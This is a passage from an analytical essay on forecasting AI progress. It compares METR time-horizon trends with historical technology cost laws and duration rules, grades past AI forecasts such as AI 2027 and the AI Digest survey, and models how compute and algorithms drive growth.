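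If the horizon keeps doubling at roughly its recent pace or faster, it will probably reach a working month in 2027 or 2028. The steady and accelerating curves give dates less than a year apart, with overlapping intervals. But the data don't show whether the doubling will continue. In the LessWrong analysis, the saturating curve fitted as well as the others and almost never reached a month. To judge how likely a plateau is, a forecaster needs evidence about what drives progress, such as how much longer companies can increase spending on compute.

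The data provide almost no basis for choosing between the curves' ten-year forecasts, which differ by 44 doublings, a factor of more than ten trillion. The forecast depends on the assumption behind whichever curve the forecaster picks. AI Futures considers it reasonable to extend METR's straight line for at least the next few years, but would never confidently extend it for thirty.

More measurements would help, but METR may not be able to keep making them. Kokotajlo worries that tasks long enough to test the strongest models are becoming so expensive that METR will give up measuring horizons by 2027, and that nobody will then be able to tell steady growth from growth that accelerates towards infinity. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes a plausible future in which METR can tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's horizon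 is over 200 hours, which is only a little more than two doublings beyond a working week.

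## How long do technology trends last, and how far ahead can they be trusted?

METR's record of AI progress is too short to show whether the doubling will continue, but researchers have decades of yearly cost data for many other technologies, from milk to transistors. They can test forecasts on this data by hindcasting, which means hiding the later years and predicting them from the earlier ones, much as Epoch AI did to test its curves.

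### Two rules for falling costs

Researchers use the name Moore's law both for the doubling of transistors on a chip and for a general rule that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aeroplane manufacture, proposed that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Under this rule, known as Wright's law, progress depends on how much people have produced rather than how much time has passed, perhaps because they learn by doing.

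In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four variants on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, with records covering 10 to 39 years. For each starting year, they fitted every formula to the earlier data and forecast the later costs, which produced 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Their fitted values imply that a typical forecast misses the true cost by about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten and a factor of 3 after twenty. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

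The two laws nearly tied because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If production doubles every three years, forecasting that costs fall by a quarter with each doubling is the same as forecasting that they fall by a quarter every three years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) confirmed this with 51 products. Its Wright's law forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

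Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if production stopped growing. Solar panels have become roughly a quarter cheaper each time the total ever made has doubled, which has happened every three years. If factories kept making the same number of panels every year, the next doubling would take about 4.3 years, the one after that 8.7, and the third 17. Under Wright's law, the next three price cuts would take equally long, while under Moore's law each would still take three years. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to show which law is right.

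### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*).

Here *μ* is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Shocks accumulate, so if a shortage raises the price this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

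To forecast *τ* years ahead, they started from the latest cost and added *τ* times the average yearly change over the past *m* years. Such a forecast goes wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, and after *τ* years their combined variance is *τK*². The estimate of *μ* is also slightly off, with variance *K*²/*m*, and this mistake repeats every year, so it contributes *τ*²*K*²/*m*. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

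*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

Forecasters have to estimate *K* as well, which multiplies the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) at every distance.

With seven years of data, the bracket equals 8/7 for a forecast one year ahead and 14 for a forecast seven years ahead. The seven-year forecast therefore has 12.25 times the variance and 3.5 times the typical error. Over short distances, most of the error comes from new shocks, and the error grows roughly as the square root of *τ*. Beyond *m* years, most comes from misjudging the trend, and the error grows almost in proportion to *τ*.

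Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 forecasts, each of which used only six years of costs and looked up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. The likely reason is that shocks cluster, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Their corrected formula allows for this. For seven years of data, the two versions give these typical errors, relative to the error one year ahead:

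| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Clustered shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 14 | 6.1 | 8.1 |

The faster a technology improves, the less a given error in forecasting its cost shifts the predicted date. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, with a *K* of 0.24. For transistors, the simple formula gives a typical error of a factor of 2.5 after seven years, which is less than two years' progress. Solar panels improved by about 10% a year, with a *K* of 0.15. Their typical error after seven years is smaller, a factor of 1.75, but it equals more than five years' progress. A forecaster could therefore have predicted roughly when transistors would reach a given price, but not when solar panels would.

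These results probably make extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. Someone forecasting halfway through the record would not have known which technologies to drop. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast over long horizons. Still, the error formula worked reasonably well even though several trends in the data broke.

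### Trends that ended and trends that didn't

On 28 July 1976 a US Air Force SR-71 Blackbird flew at 3,530 km/h, which is still the record for a crewed jet. Until then, engineers had kept raising the record by switching to new kinds of engine as the old ones neared their limits.

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs each second, rose from 5 MHz in Intel's 8086 in 1978 to 3.8 GHz in its Pentium 4 in 2004, doubling about every 2.7 years. Heat then slowed the increase, and the fastest desktop processors now run at about 6 GHz instead of the roughly 1,000 GHz the old trend would have predicted. But the number of transistors on each chip kept growing, and manufacturers used them to put several processors on one chip. A forecast that "computer progress" would continue would therefore have been right or wrong depending on the measure.

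AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collects 11 more series, such as the land speed record and the span of the longest bridge. It counts 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average. AI Impacts judged by eye where each period began and ended. In one series, lasers made the brightest artificial light ten billion times more intense in 16 years, but it then got no brighter for 19 years. The possible causes of the plateaus that AI Impacts lists include physical limits, wars that diverted researchers, and cheap fuel that made efficient tractors less worthwhile. Past performance data would not reveal most of these causes in advance.

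Other trends have outlasted predictions of their end. In the early 1980s, many engineers believed that light could not be used to print chip features smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. Manufacturers now use it to print far smaller ones, and transistor density has kept rising, partly because the industry used Moore's law as a target. According to *The real cost of sequencing*, this long exponential is a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each new technique. Solar panels cost $256 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. Their price rose for several years in the 2000s because materials became expensive, and someone fitting a curve then might well have concluded that the trend was over.

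Forecasts of solar installation have been both too low and too high. The International Energy Agency's yearly outlooks repeatedly expected growth to level off, but it didn't. Farmer and Lafond extended solar energy's exponential growth and projected that it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024, solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

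### A trend must end, but when?

People often answer AI forecasts by pointing out that "every exponential curve eventually flattens", as Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) puts it. The article adds that the open question is how many doublings come first.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander accepts that exponential trends eventually flatten into sigmoids but argues that this doesn't tell us when they will flatten. He gives examples of forecasters who wrongly expected a trend to level off around the time of their forecasts. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but in many countries they kept falling. His top example is the sigmoid that Ge and his colleagues fitted to METR's data, which the next models soon exceeded.

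He thinks the best remedy is to understand the process. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when an epidemic will peak. Sceptics who claim that AI will level off before some worrying point should either explain what will stop it or, if they treat AI as a black box, adopt a default based on how long the trend has lasted.

The logic is sound, and it shows that the slogan can't support a claim about any particular date. His examples are weaker evidence, because he picked them for being wrong. It would be just as easy to list forecasters who extended a trend just before it stopped, such as anyone who predicted faster jets in 1976. The reply also doesn't show that AI will reach any particular level, and someone who says the trend will stop at some unknown point isn't making a mistake.

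### Guessing the remaining life from the age

Alexander's default is known as Lindy's law, after a New York delicatessen where comedians speculated about how long shows would run. The physicist J. Richard Gott published a version of it in 1993. Suppose someone comes across a process at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The remaining life is at least *Y* times the present age whenever that fraction is at most 1/(1 + *Y*), so

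P(remaining life ≥ *Y* × age) = 1 / (1 + *Y*).

Alexander takes AI's current trend to be about seven years old, since many people date the scaling up of language models from 2019. If the chance that a trend continues for at least *Y* times its current age is 1/(1 + *Y*), this one has a 50% chance of lasting at least seven more years, a 75% chance of lasting at least 2.3 more, and a 25% chance of lasting at least 21 more. The chance that it ends within two years is 22%. Gott's usual 95% interval for the time remaining would run from about two months to 273 years.

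The forecast depends heavily on the start date. By Alexander's wording, a trend's age should be counted from its last change, and Epoch AI found that several measures sped up with the first reasoning models in 2024. A two-year-old trend has even odds of changing within two years, rather than 22%. That change could be another speed-up.

#### Is the observer at a random moment?

Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that Gott's reasoning fails as soon as we know the age. Half of all dogs alive today are in the first half of their lives, but a twelve-year-old dog doesn't have an even chance of reaching 24. In 1999 Caves, a physicist, listed the six dogs over ten years old that belonged to people in his department. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. All six dogs had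 died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

Caves's alternative is to start with what we know about how long such things last, rule out lifetimes shorter than the present age, and rescale the remaining probabilities. This gives Gott's formula only if the starting probabilities are proportional to 1/*T*², where *T* is the total lifetime. Such probabilities imply that the process has no characteristic time scale, but dogs and most human institutions have one.

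In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), the philosophers Monton and Kierland defend Gott's rule for cases of real ignorance. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been spouting for a few minutes and another that has been spouting for years. The visitor should surely expect the older one to last longer. Monton and Kierland agree with Caves that the rule no longer applies once any real information is available, so their disagreement is more about Gott's arguments than about when to use his rule.

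*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives a justification that doesn't involve random observers. If we are unsure how fragile each thing is, old things can have longer futures even if nothing becomes sturdier with age, because the fragile ones tend to disappear early. Suppose each trend has its own constant risk of ending per year, these risks are exponentially distributed across trends, and half of all trends last at least *b* years. A trend of age *a* then has a median remaining life of *a* + *b* years. Gott's rule is the case where *b* is close to zero. If *b* were ten years, a seven-year-old trend would have a median of 17 years left and about an 11% chance of ending within two.

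The AI Impacts list gives a rough check on Gott's rule. Its periods of progress add up to about 460 years, and 18 of them ended in plateaus, or one for every 26 years of progress. If trends end at that constant rate, the chance of one ending is about 8% over two years, about a third of the figure from Gott's rule, and 24% over seven years, about half of the figure from Gott's rule. But AI Impacts counted only plateaus of five years or more and may have missed shorter pauses.

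In July 1976 the trend in the airspeed record was almost 73 years old. The rule based on the random-moment assumption gave it even odds of continuing until 2049 and about a 1% chance of stopping within a year, but it stopped at once. This doesn't refute the rule, because we chose the date knowing that the trend was about to stop. Across all dates between 1903 and 1976, the rule's median forecast of the time remaining would have been too short half the time and too long the other half.

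Today's forecasters may not be observing AI at a random moment either. People pay most attention to a trend when its absolute gains are largest, which in a sigmoid is around the inflection point, where the exponential phase ends. If interest in AI follows this pattern, AI's exponential phase probably has less time left than the rule suggests.

### How AI differs

Farmer and Lafond needed a unit that stayed the same for decades, and they struggled to find one. A kilowatt-hour doesn't change, but a television made in 1990 is a different product from one made in 1950. AI measures change much faster. METR's measure uses human working time, a fairly steady unit, but its estimate of the recent doubling time was still about 20% shorter after the tasks changed.

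METR's series is also short, covering seven years, or about two if the relevant trend began in 2024. For a forecast seven years ahead, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error 1.5 times as large with two years of data as with seven, even before allowing for the difficulty of estimating *K* from so little data.

They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable, with *K* roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in the logarithm of cost. The fastest in their data, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.84 a year on that scale. METR's time horizon, doubling every 4.3 months, grows by 1.93 a year. If the relation held that far beyond their data, a two-year forecast from seven years of data would typically be wrong by a factor of about 11 in the time horizon. But because the horizon grows so quickly, an error of that size equals only about 15 months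 of progress.

The largest difference is how fast the inputs are growing. When Nagy and colleagues wrote, solar production was doubling about every three years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from longer training runs. This source of growth may be close to its limit, because Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Companies could make up for this by using more chips.

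Caves argues that known time scales like these should replace the duration rule. If AI progress follows something like Wright's law, it will slow when spending stops growing so fast, however steady the trend has been. If the trend continued for seven more years, the rule's median for one that began in 2019, the cost of training would multiply by about 6,400. A training run that costs $1 billion now would then cost $6.4 trillion, about a fifth of what the United States produces in a year.

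## How well have forecasts made from AI trends turned out?

Farmer and Lafond could score thousands of forecasts because the costs of many technologies have long records. AI has far fewer scored forecasts, most of them made since 2021. They are of three kinds: benchmark scores about a year ahead, the timing of changes in a trend's slope, and effects such as revenue. Forecasters have become fairly good at predicting scores but have mostly missed changes of slope. Their best-documented revenue forecast was about half the true figure.

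### The surprises of 2022

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters' central prediction for 30 June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, another of the benchmarks, they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. The forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected as much as 52% on MATH by 2025, but models nearly reached that score three years early.

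The 50.3% came from a single model, Minerva, whose developers published the result on the day the forecasts were for. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

The forecasters had almost no trend to extend, because only a few models had attempted MATH and all had scored badly. The history of other new benchmarks might have helped. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication, which would have justified a much wider range of forecasts for MATH. Although progress on MATH was faster than forecast, models improved a little more slowly than predicted at recognising images altered to fool them.

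The next round went better. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Steinhardt had looked at overall trends and also listed specific improvements he expected, such as larger models and better prompts, most of which happened. The paid forecasters again did badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

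The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, brought together 169 people. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave these probabilities to outcomes that then occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
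|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. But better language models drove all four, so the forecasts were closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

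The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. On all the questions that had come due, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. This is good evidence for extrapolation, although the rules did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

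An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasts in an earlier Metaculus AI forecasting tournament had no overall bias toward expecting too much or too little progress. The crowd's accuracy was barely better than chance.

### Scores for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores in the table below are the best known after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and the last column divides the predicted gain by the actual gain.

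| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Predicted gain / actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.77 |

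On RE-Bench, a score of 0 is the quality of the code a model starts with, and 1 is a human expert's result. The forecast may have been further below what the best models could do than it looks, because the 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score, and nobody had run two other strong models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on the test.

The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Only a few dozen respondents explained their answers. Some of them thought the tasks looked hard and did not extend the benchmark's existing trend. Others expected companies not to disclose high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

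The respondents' forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, although their reasoning was sound. They argued that companies train specifically for this benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly through the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI's reviewer agreed with these arguments and could not explain why progress fell short of the forecast. Flawed questions were probably not the reason, since they make up only 5% to 10% of the test.

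### AI 2027's grades

The AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. Its own review in early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue times twelve) reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, including that AI agents would be useful to programmers but unreliable.

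How accurate the time-horizon forecast was depends on which prediction is used. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group published, which contained an error and was the one readers saw in 2025.

The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group graded 15 predictions, 7 of them about compute. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category because it considers compute less informative than direct measures of capability. That is a fair reason, but it would be more convincing if the group had fixed the method before the results came in.

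In mid-2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. By then it had dropped the older benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench, so the two grades are not strictly comparable. A single event can also change a grade substantially. In a comment on a Second Thoughts article, one of the graders said the valuation prediction had gone from 44% of the expected pace to roughly on trend within a few months.

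These grades overstate how wrong the authors were about AI, because the scenario ran faster than their median expectations. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group also uses the grades to forecast that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. That forecast is another trend extrapolation, since it assumes that progress will keep lagging the scenario by the same proportion.

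### METR's trend after March 2025

When METR published its first chart in March 2025, the longest horizon on it was about one hour, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before. Besides its seven-month doubling time, METR noted that models released since 2024 seemed to be doubling their horizons about every four months, but it had only a handful of data points. Starting from one hour in February 2025, the two rates give these forecasts:

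| Model | Months later | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 h | 4.8 h | 4.9 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 h | 7.2 h | 12 h |
| GPT-6 Astra, as reported in November 2026 | 21 | 8 h | 38 h | about 40 h |

The forecast that assumed a doubling every seven months was too low by a factor of two after nine months and by a factor of five after 21 months. At that rate, models would have reached tasks that take a working week about 16 months later than they did. The forecast that assumed a doubling every four months was very accurate, though the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a newer set of tasks, and the one for Opus 4.6 is very imprecise.

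METR's measurement methods probably don't explain the faster pace. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time. The stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found unusually easy can't explain the recent growth either, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it.

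In March 2025, nobody could reliably tell which slope to trust, and later data could mislead as well. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes in November. That is a doubling every eight months, so for a few weeks the fast growth appeared to be over. On 19 December, METR added Opus 4.5, which was released five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had a horizon of 289 minutes. Adding that one model cut the doubling time since o3 from eight months to four and a half.

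### Predicting a change of pace

The LessWrong forecaster who expected reinforcement learning to run out of room for growth predicted early in 2026 that the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of the year. In November the reported doubling time at 50% success was about 3.6 months, so the forecast has failed so far on that measure, though the forecaster had said the slowdown might take until 2027. Naam observed slower recent growth in the 80% horizons, which gives the forecast some support.

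Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but by spring he had changed his mind. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he attributes one of his errors to underestimating AIs on programming jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas, such as rebuilding an existing program. He had expected models' 50% horizons on these jobs to be about 4 times METR's figures, and now put the factor at about 20. On such jobs an AI can write its own tests and correct its work until it passes them, so an occasional mistake does little harm. Greenblatt had accounted for how easy checking helps companies train models, but not for how it helps a model while it works.

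Greenblatt underestimated the pace again after that update. Zvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR then estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the interval around that estimate as 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind the report's wider conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

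*AI 2027* predicted an acceleration, with AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The match with METR's figure is partly a coincidence, since METR measured the growth of benchmark scores and attributed most, but not all, of the increase to AI. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI's effect on research speed was well behind this prediction. Still, *AI 2027* got the direction right with its theory that AI would speed up AI research, when many people reading the trend line expected steady growth or a slowdown.

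### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and now works at METR, placed third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She expected the longest 50% time horizon to be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be less than 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40. She extended the long-run trend and added a few hours in case the faster recent pace continued.

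The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is close to the top of that range. Her median was too low, as she wrote within weeks in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, but her uncertainty was about right. METR's staff did similarly. In an informal poll in late 2025, about a dozen of them gave, on average, a 68% chance that the longest horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours.

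The AI Futures Project's model instead predicted too much progress. The central run that had been on pace in early 2026 predicted an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon is a third of that. If its 80% horizon is 4 to 10 times shorter than its 50% horizon, as for earlier models, the forecast is 12 to 30 times too high. The forecast looked excellent after nine months but was far too high after twenty, because growth sped up less than it predicted.

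In January 2026 the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November. Epoch AI estimated that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which would have put the best model at 168 in November 2026. Cotra used a slightly steeper trend and forecast 169 for the end of December. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 exceeded both figures with a score of 174, a gain of 20 points in a year, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied it.

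The trend was therefore 6 points too low, or about five months of progress at the old rate. That is a small error for a forecast a year ahead, but it also suggests the slope may have changed, because a gain of 20 points in a year is over 40% faster than the trend. Two strong releases aren't enough to tell, since a model released a few months early would have the same effect. If the pace has changed, this is the second time in under three years that a straight line through ECI has turned out too shallow.

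### Revenue and other effects

Forecasts of AI's effects were less accurate than forecasts of benchmark scores over the same year. The AI Digest respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion at the end of 2025, and Cotra predicted about $17 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of this error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey put it at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but the true figure that December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI notes that these respondents were probably more confident of rapid progress than almost anyone else, and still expected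 too little revenue.

The forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical and biological risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had focused on whether a model could invent a new kind of weapon, but a model could also meet OpenAI's rule by giving beginners meaningful help.

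Not all revenue forecasts have been too low. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that a company's AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. In the spring of 2026, the highest rate at any company was about $60 billion. Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, with a range from $60 billion to $300 billion. This range is much wider than her range for time horizons, which seems right given how the 2025 forecasts turned out.

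### How much the record can show

These forecasts provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, so five accurate predictions for 2025 are only slightly better evidence than one. The errors on MATH and MMLU are also related, because the same language models produced both sets of scores. The median forecast looks reliable if judged only on 2025 and useless if judged only on 2022.

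Accuracy about next year also does little to show who is right about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on questions whose answers were already known and their beliefs about the risk of human catastrophe by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected such machines later. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still doubt that high scores mean human-level machines are much closer.

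Many forecasters grade their own predictions, so the grades may be generous. *Predictions* (2026), from the yearly State of AI Report, grades the report's ten forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20% if the partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. *Predictions* advises readers to be suspicious of the partial grades, and it prints each forecast's original wording and a reason for each verdict. The AI Futures Project's published spreadsheet serves the same purpose. These records let outsiders redo the grading, but they don't make it impartial.

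Some forecasts are never scored. The AI Digest survey's question about persuasion had no answer because OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk categories in 2025. In the METR poll, staff gave about a 40% chance that METR would have no comparable time horizon to report at the end of 2026, because it might not have enough long tasks. A benchmark is most likely to become useless when models improve faster than its makers expected, so forecasts that were too low are the most likely to go unscored.

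## What keeps the trend going, and what could change its slope?

Forecasts of AI progress have gone wrong mainly when the pace changed, and a line fitted to past scores can't predict such changes. A forecaster who knows what has raised the scores can ask whether those causes will continue. For example, companies order chips and plan data centres well in advance, so they can estimate next year's supply of computing power without looking at a benchmark. If one cause runs out, the forecaster can work out how much growth the others will still supply.

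### What goes into a better model

AI developers turn four inputs into better models. They use compute both to train models and to run experiments. They find better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. They choose the data and the training methods, which determine what a model learns. All of this takes research labour, which until recently only people supplied.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, count better algorithms as extra compute, as the AI Futures Project's model does. They estimate that the time horizon grows as this effective compute to the power 0.454, so ten times as much makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Suppose training compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, which is their estimate. Effective compute then grows 14-fold, and the horizon grows by a factor of

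14^0.454 ≈ 3.3,

which is a doubling about every seven months. Compute supplies slightly more than half of that growth.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year by subtracting the growth in compute from METR's trend, so the match with METR's original doubling time doesn't test their method. An earlier estimate of algorithmic progress was about the same. But the 95% interval on the 3.5-fold figure runs from 2-fold to 37-fold a year, so the split between compute and algorithms is very rough.

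The figure for algorithms includes data and training methods, whose importance has varied. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published the company's measure of how well its models do this, the log of perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the score then barely moved until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's gains in those years must have come almost entirely from later stages of training, including the switch to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

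The figures depend on how each model splits up text and on a small set of test data, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. If the shape is real, it is also a reason not to rely on one known cause. A forecaster who knew only that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled in 2024 would have predicted a plateau, and would have done worse than someone who simply extended METR's line.

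### If growth in compute slows

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, that is half the earlier rate. The largest training runs have been growing almost fivefold a year, so they use a rising share of the computing power sold. If the largest run used 2% of this year's new computing power and both rates continued, the largest run five years from now would use more than half of that year's.

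Whitfill and colleagues worked out what slower growth in compute would do to time horizons. Their model has three steps:

1. The horizon depends on *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the multiplier that better algorithms provide.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, at a rate proportional to *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*. Here *E* is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, *λ* sets how much extra compute speeds up the search, and *β* sets how much harder new ideas become to find.
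3. Dividing that rate by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. It can hold steady only if the logarithm of *A* grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as the logarithm of *E*.

Training and experiments both use compute, so a shortage slows progress through both. If training compute *C* and experiment compute *E* grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

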